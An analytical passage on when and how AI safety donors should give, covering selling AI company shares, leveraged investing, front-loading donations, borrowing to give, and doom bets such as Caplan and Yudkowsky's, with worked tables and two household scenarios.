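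Suppose a donor put $10,000 of their own money and $10,000 of borrowed money into Nvidia on 6 October, and the broker sells when the donor's own part falls below 30 percent of the holding. The broker would sell after the shares fell 29 percent, leaving the donor with about $4,300. If the broker had waited until 20 November, the donor would have had $500. On 23 November the shares jumped by roughly 30 percent after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, though they were falling again two days later. After the jump, a donor who had not borrowed would have had about $6,900 for each $10,000 invested, but the donor whose broker had sold would have missed the rise.

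Holding shares in several AI companies gave little protection. On 25 November, Nvidia and Anthropic each fell about 7 percent, the data-centre company CoreWeave fell 10.6 percent, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank fell nearly 15 percent, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Bomey attributes the November falls to doubts about AI spending, tighter credit, the scandal around Huang and votes against new data centres. These causes had little to do with how close AGI was, so a mission hedge in these shares would have lost much of its value just as forecasters moved their dates forward.

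### The case for selling at once

In autumn 2025, a group writing on LessWrong urged people with shares in leading AI companies to immediately sell and donate most of what they planned to give to AI safety. They admitted that their case was one-sided, since they expected readers to know the arguments for keeping the shares.

Like Kaufman a little later, they expected the field to have far more money within one or two years. The safety community was worth tens of billions of dollars but spent only a few percent of that a year. They also thought that early gifts would help organisations use the later money, and that good projects already lacked funding.

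Their newer argument was about politics. Safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence US policy, while people in the AI industry had announced more than $100 million to fight regulation. The opponents of regulation also own AI shares. If the shares multiply by ten, both sides have ten times as much to spend, so a safety donor who waited has gained no advantage.

The rest of the case was about owning the shares at all:

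- Apart from Moskovitz's fortune, most of the community's wealth was in Anthropic and other AI companies, so one crash could hit nearly every donor.
- Private shares are hard to sell when a good opportunity comes up.
- Very high returns are most likely if AGI comes soon, and in that case the donor will regret not having given earlier.
- Holding one company's shares is a risk to the owner's own finances.

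People who wanted to keep betting on AI could do so, the group suggested, with listed companies such as Nvidia and Google.

Some replies questioned whether a wave of money was coming. One person had expected a surge of donors after a 2023 public statement on extinction risk and hadn't seen it. Another thought Open Philanthropy could already spend ten times as much if it wanted to, so a lack of money was not what held the field back. A third person half hoped the shareholders would wait, because they thought people at AI companies were poor judges of which safety work is useful. Coefficient Giving's growth since then counts against the first reply but partly supports the second, because this funder sped up mainly by changing how it works.

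Another commenter compared AI company equity with listed shares bought on credit. An investor who matched each dollar of their own with one borrowed at 5.5 percent interest would have earned about 120 percent a year on Nvidia shares since January 2021, or roughly 40-fold in total. A similar holding of Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC had returned about 64 percent a year. The commenter doubted that holders of AI company equity had done much better, but acknowledged picking the examples with hindsight. Anyone who bought Nvidia shares this way at their peak in late 2021 would have lost everything within a year.

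### How the advice has turned out

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion, 8.2 times as much, when it listed fourteen months later. Existing shares rose by less than that because Anthropic issued new ones along the way. Canelakes reports that it raised $81.3 billion in the listing, which is about 5 percent of the company's value, and it also issued shares to staff and in earlier funding rounds. If the new shares add up to a quarter of the company, each old share rose to about six times its earlier value.

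Most holders still have to wait for the lock-ups to end in spring 2027. Assuming the same yearly risks as before, there is about an 89 percent chance that money will still matter then and that the donor will still give it. The table shows how many times as much good a dollar given in September 2025 has to do as one given in May 2027 to match holding the shares.

| Share price in May 2027 | New shares are 10% of the company | 25% | 40% |
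|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (the listing price) | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| $42 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| $17 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If a gift's effects grew as fast as the field, by 20 to 40 percent a year, the gift would be worth only 1.4 to 1.8 times as much by May 2027. New money entering the field adds to the advantage of giving early. AI safety received between $430 million and $1 billion in 2025, so if it receives $2.6 billion in 2027, giving will have grown 2.6-fold to sixfold. At η = 1, and if the field can use 30 percent more money each year, a dollar given early would do 1.5 to 3.5 times as much good as one given later. If both effects are real and close to the top of these ranges, an early gift just about matches a share that kept its listing price. The two effects overlap, though, because earlier gifts are part of the reason the field can use more money.

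So far, an Anthropic shareholder who ignored the advice has probably done more for AI safety than one who sold and gave to a typical project, provided they do give the money. That could change, since the required figure would drop to about 3 if Anthropic's shares fell as Nvidia's did. An early gift to something far better than the typical project could also have done more than holding the shares. And one company's rise is weak evidence about whether the advice was sensible in 2025, when Anthropic could have failed.

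Nvidia, the group's fallback, did much worse than Anthropic. Someone who switched to it would have made about 6 percent in the year to 5 November 2026, then lost a third of what remained over the next two weeks.

### Investing extremely well

The LessWrong writer who estimated the field's future wealth takes a different view and calls it "crucial to invest extremely well rather than merely well". The writer thinks someone who invests cleverly, aggressively and without paying tax could multiply their share of the world's wealth by 400 on average before superintelligence arrives. In this estimate, an average AI investment provides a factor of 15, and the rest comes from borrowing and choosing better companies. The writer calls the estimate unstable.

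If the 15-fold rise happened over four years, the growth formula gives an average return of about 68 percent a year. With a volatility of 50 percent, an investor who held 2.3 times their own money would multiply it by 400 on average, but typically by about 28. If the average return were only 25 percent, the same investor would typically lose almost half their money. A commenter objected that borrowing risks a total loss in worlds only slightly different from the expected one. At 2.3 times, an investor who didn't sell on the way down would lose everything in a fall of 43 percent, and Nvidia fell further than that in six weeks.

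The writer cites two hedge funds as evidence. The better known is Situational Awareness, which belongs to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. It had $1.5 billion in October 2025, according to Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund shows* (2025). Funds like these are usually open only to wealthy investors, and the writer expects that their fees might halve the gain. The profits also don't necessarily go to AI safety, even if the manager worries about AI.

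Even on the writer's own figures, a small donor should give now. The writer guesses that $1 billion given to AI safety nonprofits today does as much good as lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. The same sum, invested and then spent on computing power during the intelligence explosion, is worth about 0.04 points if it grows as fast as the community's average investment, and perhaps 0.1 if the donor invests better. The writer puts so much weight on investing well because the field expects far more money than its nonprofits could use before superintelligence, and that surplus is a problem mainly for large shareholders.

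### When to sell

If Anthropic shares rise, a donor who holds them now has more to give, but each dollar does less good because most other donors own the same shares and can also give more. Suppose the share price and total giving to AI safety rise by the same factor over the next two years. At η = 1, the donor's gain in wealth exactly cancels the fall in the value of each dollar. There is only a 64 percent chance that the money will still matter and the donor will still give it, so no price rise is large enough to make waiting better. At η = 0.5, the shares would have to rise about 2.4-fold for waiting to be better, which would value Anthropic at roughly $3.7 trillion before any further dilution.

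Real giving will follow the price less closely than this, since donors are slow to pay out and only part of Coefficient Giving's money is in AI. The link also matters much less to a donor who supports groups that Anthropic's money won't reach. Such a donor could reasonably keep some of the shares, though the growth formula is a reason not to hold everything in one company. From 1960 to 2015, the shares of a typical large US company were about two and a half times as volatile as the whole market.

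Tax affects how a donor should sell. A donor who diversifies by selling shares that are almost all profit must first pay capital gains tax. Based on returns from 1973 to 2013, diversifying takes about four years to make up for a 15 percent tax and about eleven years to make up for a 33 percent tax, close to the top rate in California. A donor who expects AGI around 2030 may not have that long. In the United States, donors can avoid the tax by giving the shares directly to a charity or by moving them into a donor-advised fund that sells them. The yearly deduction for gifts of shares is capped at 30 percent of income, so a donor with a large holding and a modest salary may want to spread the gifts over several years, but would remain exposed to the share price during that time.

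## Giving a lifetime's donations early and borrowing to do it

Most small donors give from their salaries and have no AI shares to sell. They can still front-load, which means giving a lifetime's planned donations within a few years, using savings, a larger part of their salary or a loan.

### What front-loading gains and costs

Suppose a donor earns $80,000 a year and plans to give $8,000 a year for thirty years, or $240,000 in all. They could give the same total by donating half their income for six years. The six-year plan costs them more because the money has less time to grow before they give it. At a return of 5 percent after inflation, the thirty-year plan costs $129,000 in today's money and the six-year plan costs $213,000.

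The table shows how much of the $240,000 arrives before AGI on average, if the yearly chance of AGI stays constant.

| | 10% for 30 years | 50% for 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the donor in today's money | $129,000 | $213,000 |
| Arrives in time, Metaculus median (late 2030) | $50,000 | $162,000 |
| Arrives in time, expert panel's median (2050) | $163,000 | $224,000 |

If the Metaculus median is right, the fast plan gets about twice as much money to the cause in time as the slow plan, per dollar of cost to the donor. If the median is 2050, the slow plan gets about a fifth more. Front-loading therefore makes sense only if timelines are short or there is some other reason to think later income will be worth less to the cause, such as Kaufman's expectation that Anthropic's staff will soon be giving a lot.

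A donor who expects AGI soon doesn't have to give everything in the first year. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* assumes a median of seven years until AGI and no chance of it in the first three. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to give about 20 percent of the donor's wealth at the start and then make smaller gifts, redoing the calculation before each one.

### How a loan works out

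Suppose a donor borrows $50,000 for five years at 8 percent, gives it all away, and repays the loan in five equal payments, one at the end of each year. Each payment is about $12,500. Interest makes up $4,000 of the first payment and about $900 of the last. The donor pays $62,600 in all.

Without the loan, the donor could give the same $12,500 each year as they earned it, and the cause would get $62,600 instead of $50,000. The early gift therefore has to do at least a quarter more good per dollar than the yearly gifts would. Since the payments are spread over five years, the loan breaks even if a dollar does 7.4 percent less good for each year it is delayed.

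The next table compares the $50,000 gift with giving the payments as the donor earns them. The last two columns show how much of those payments would arrive before AGI on average, so borrowing is better wherever that amount is below $50,000.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Total repaid | In time, median 2030 | In time, median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11,500 | $57,700 | $35,000 | $53,000 |
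| 8% | $12,500 | $62,600 | $38,000 | $57,000 |
| 12% | $13,900 | $69,400 | $42,000 | $64,000 |
| 20% | $16,700 | $83,600 | $51,000 | $77,000 |

Under the Metaculus median, borrowing is better at any interest rate below about 19 percent. Under the panel's median, the rate has to be below 3 percent, and few people can borrow that cheaply.

A loan also removes the risk that the donor stops giving. MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* compares borrowing to tying oneself to the mast, because it turns a later decision to be generous into a decision to pay a debt. If the donor had a 5 percent chance of stopping each year, the $38,000 in the table would fall to about $33,000.

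MacAskill thinks it odd that people accept government borrowing for social programmes but might call a donor who borrows fanatical. One commenter on *Practical limits to giving now and the haste consideration* suspected that many donors share their instinctive aversion to such loans, and suggested that the reasons for it might show what is wrong with giving as much as possible now. Another replied that donors who believe early gifts do so much more good should take the loan, and that people hold back because debt feels bad. Both may be right, since the loan has costs that the table leaves out.

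### Donors who gave from their savings

According to Kaufman's published accounts, his family gave $142,000 in 2025, which was 81 percent of their income. They took $72,000 of the donations from ordinary savings and also paid $52,000 into retirement accounts. Their net worth still rose 18 percent after inflation because their retirement investments did well.

Kaufman sees roughly three futures. If AI goes very badly, savings are mostly useless, and if it goes very well, his family won't need them. Savings would improve the family's life only if AI turns out not to matter much and the world stays financially normal, which he thinks is becoming unlikely. He gives a 55 percent chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028, made up of 10 percent for disaster, 10 percent for a very good outcome and 35 percent for something strange and not clearly good. He warns readers not to put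 much weight on these numbers.

He also checked what would happen if he were wrong. If the family paid off the mortgage, they would have about $1 million left, and annual withdrawals of 4 percent plus rent from tenants would bring in about $100,000 a year before tax. Few donors have that much to fall back on. One commenter on Kaufman's post said they had front-loaded so heavily that they had very little money they could access. Another, with much smaller retirement savings, felt anxious and wondered whether to stop pushing themselves to give more.

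Dan Pandori promised that until 2030 he would give away the money he would otherwise save, though he doesn't cite AI as the reason. *Dan Pandori's Quick takes* lists exceptions that other donors could copy. He can keep his savings in line with inflation and pay the maximum into his retirement account, where his employer adds 50 cents for each dollar. He spends only about 5 percent of his income, and he and his wife don't want children.

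### Bets that pay one side first

Some people who fear that AI will kill everyone have raised money through bets. The optimist pays now, and the pessimist repays more on a set date if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could end the world. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still living on Earth at the start of 2030. Caplan (2017) explained that this was mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

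Yudkowsky commented the same day that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030. He said he had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars and wanted Caplan, who had a perfect betting record, to bet on the world's survival. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the deal differed from an ordinary loan, since borrowers wouldn't repay a mortgage after the world ended either.

Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, has made larger deals of this kind.

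| Who paid first | Amount | What Colbourn owes, adjusted for inflation | Approximate yearly cost above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasco Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 to PauseAI | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
| bruce, 2025 | $5,000 to PauseAI US | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 20% |
| Caplan, 2026 | $250 to Colbourn | $500 in January 2030 | 19% or more |

Grilo (2024) writes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he had come to think money does more good for farmed animals than for AI safety, and that he wanted more to give to them. He calculated that he would gain if he received at least 60 percent of the promised sum, and he expected about 90 percent.

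Several people told Colbourn that he had made a bad deal. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that he could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him, whatever he owned, because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but the rate might rise above 15 percent. In the discussion of Grilo's post, he also said he wanted to show how serious he was. He thought €10,000 would do far more for PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028, and he thought there was an even chance he would never have to repay it.

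These deals cost 20 percent a year, about the most that borrowing can be worth under the Metaculus median, so most donors with a salary would do better with a bank loan. The publicity may have made up the difference for Colbourn. But when people bet for publicity, the terms are weaker evidence of what they believe, as a critic in the same discussion pointed out.

The other problem is whether the lender can trust the borrower to repay. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a contract secured on his house wouldn't hold up in court. Setting the repayment aside would solve this, but then the bet would raise no extra money, because anyone who can lock away €20,000 could have donated €10,000 of it without the bet. bruce (2025) published a contract that others could adapt in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, but did not promise that a court would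 enforce it.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) still scoffs at the idea of human extinction through AI and says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But such borrowing makes sense only for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of extinction has a 70 percent chance of having to repay the money.

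### The ethics of borrowing

The ethical problem with borrowing to give early is that AI could take the donor's job, leaving them unable to repay the loan while the lender is still around. A donor who thinks this is likely knows about a risk that the lender hasn't priced in. The possibility that everyone dies doesn't raise the same problem, because the lender would then have no use for the money.

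A borrower can deal with this by borrowing only what they could repay by selling something they own. Colbourn said that, at worst, he would sell his rental house. One commenter was wary of accepting such bets because they thought someone sure of doom might reasonably spend everything and worry about their reputation later. Colbourn replied that this attitude of using up shared resources for short-term gain had caused the danger from AI.

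### Job loss, dependants, tax and regret

Savings are also insurance. MacAskill compares a donor who gives $100,000 over a lifetime with one who saves, keeps the money if a one-in-a-hundred disaster strikes, and otherwise gives $110,000 at the end. On average, the second donor gives $108,900 and is better protected. The example fits AI safety badly, because money given at the end of a lifetime probably comes too late. But the protection matters more if AI threatens the donor's job. In *Simon Newstead's Quick takes*, Newstead suspects that fear of losing work to AI is one reason donations haven't risen as timelines have shortened.

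If AGI comes late, the main cost of giving early is having less money for retirement. Someone who gives away $50,000 at 35 would have about $216,000 less at 65, at a return of 5 percent after inflation. Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) argues that even people with strong views about AI have a large enough chance of wanting money in old age to plan for it, and adds that US savers have several ways to use retirement accounts early. In an earlier comment on *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, he noted that means tests generally ignore these accounts and that creditors who win a lawsuit can't touch a 401(k), the usual account at private employers. By 2026 he thought his family should stop contributing and give the money away, but he didn't suggest emptying the accounts. A donor with less money can likewise give from ordinary savings before drawing on retirement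 accounts.

Giving early can either reduce or increase a donor's tax relief. According to *End of year donation taxes 101*, US donors can deduct gifts of up to 60 percent of their income in a year, and people who give less than about $15,000 usually gain nothing by itemising. Someone who earns $80,000 and gives $8,000 a year would get little or no relief, but a single $50,000 gift would let them deduct $48,000, about $33,000 more than the standard deduction. They may be able to carry the rest forward. High earners who already itemise gain less, and gifts to political campaigns aren't deductible. In Britain, MacAskill notes, charities can't reclaim more tax on a gift than the donor has paid over four years, which limits the relief when a young person borrows to give.

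Debt can also make giving feel worse. MacAskill cites studies in which giving makes people happier, and sees this as a reason to spread donations over a lifetime. A borrower gets that satisfaction once and then spends five years repaying a bank. Pandori says giving from a salary is lonely because colleagues rarely share the donor's values, and that this steadily pushes people to give less than they intended. A loan prevents that, but borrowers must keep repaying it even if they have good reasons to stop.

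### The advice to save more instead

*How much money should we be saving for retirement* mentions the opposite view, that people who expect AI to transform the economy soon should save more than usual because the stock market hasn't yet priced it in. Maresca's argument that AI could make capital more valuable also supports saving more. Wagner replied that saving everything for such a world is unwise, because it is only one of many possible futures and perhaps not a likely one.

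The disagreement is about Kaufman's strange futures, the 35 percent in which people survive but things aren't clearly good. He doubts that somewhat larger savings would help his family much in those futures, but he starts with about $1 million. For someone with $20,000, another $50,000 could pay for a move to another city or a year of living costs while they look for work. A donor can therefore accept much of the case for saving and still give generously once they have set aside a year or two of living costs. Beyond that, another $50,000 adds only about $2,000 a year at a 4 percent withdrawal rate.

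### Two households and a forecast ten years too early

Two households expect AGI at the end of 2030. At the end of 2026, each borrows $50,000 on the terms above and gives it to AI safety, instead of giving $8,000 a year. But AGI comes at the end of 2040.

| | Civil servant, no dependants | Freelance translator, partner at home, two children |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after tax | $80,000 | $80,000 |
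| Yearly living costs | $45,000 | $70,000 |
| Savings in 2026 | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Left over each year after the loan payment | $22,500 | −$2,500 |

The civil servant repays the loan comfortably by the end of 2031. The payments use up nearly eight years of planned giving, so they give nothing more until late 2034, then go back to $8,000 a year. By the end of 2040, AI safety has received about $99,000, compared with $112,000 if they had never borrowed. The difference is the $12,600 paid in interest. Had AGI come in 2030 as forecast, borrowing would have got $50,000 to AI safety in time instead of $32,000. If these were the only two possible dates, borrowing would be worthwhile for someone who thought the early one at least 41 percent likely.

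The translator's household has to draw on savings from the start. At the end of 2028, software takes over most of the translator's work, and the only job they can find pays $40,000. The family runs $42,500 a year short, so its remaining $20,000 lasts less than six months, and it still owes the bank $32,300. Without the loan, it would have had $29,000 and could have stopped giving at once and managed for almost a year. AGI is still twelve years away, too late to make the debt irrelevant.

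The translator could instead have spent the first year raising the family's savings to $35,000, enough for six months, and then given whatever was left each year. If they were sure about the short forecast, they could have given more than 10 percent for as long as the work lasted. They could also have stopped giving the month the work dried up, whereas the bank would still have required loan payments.
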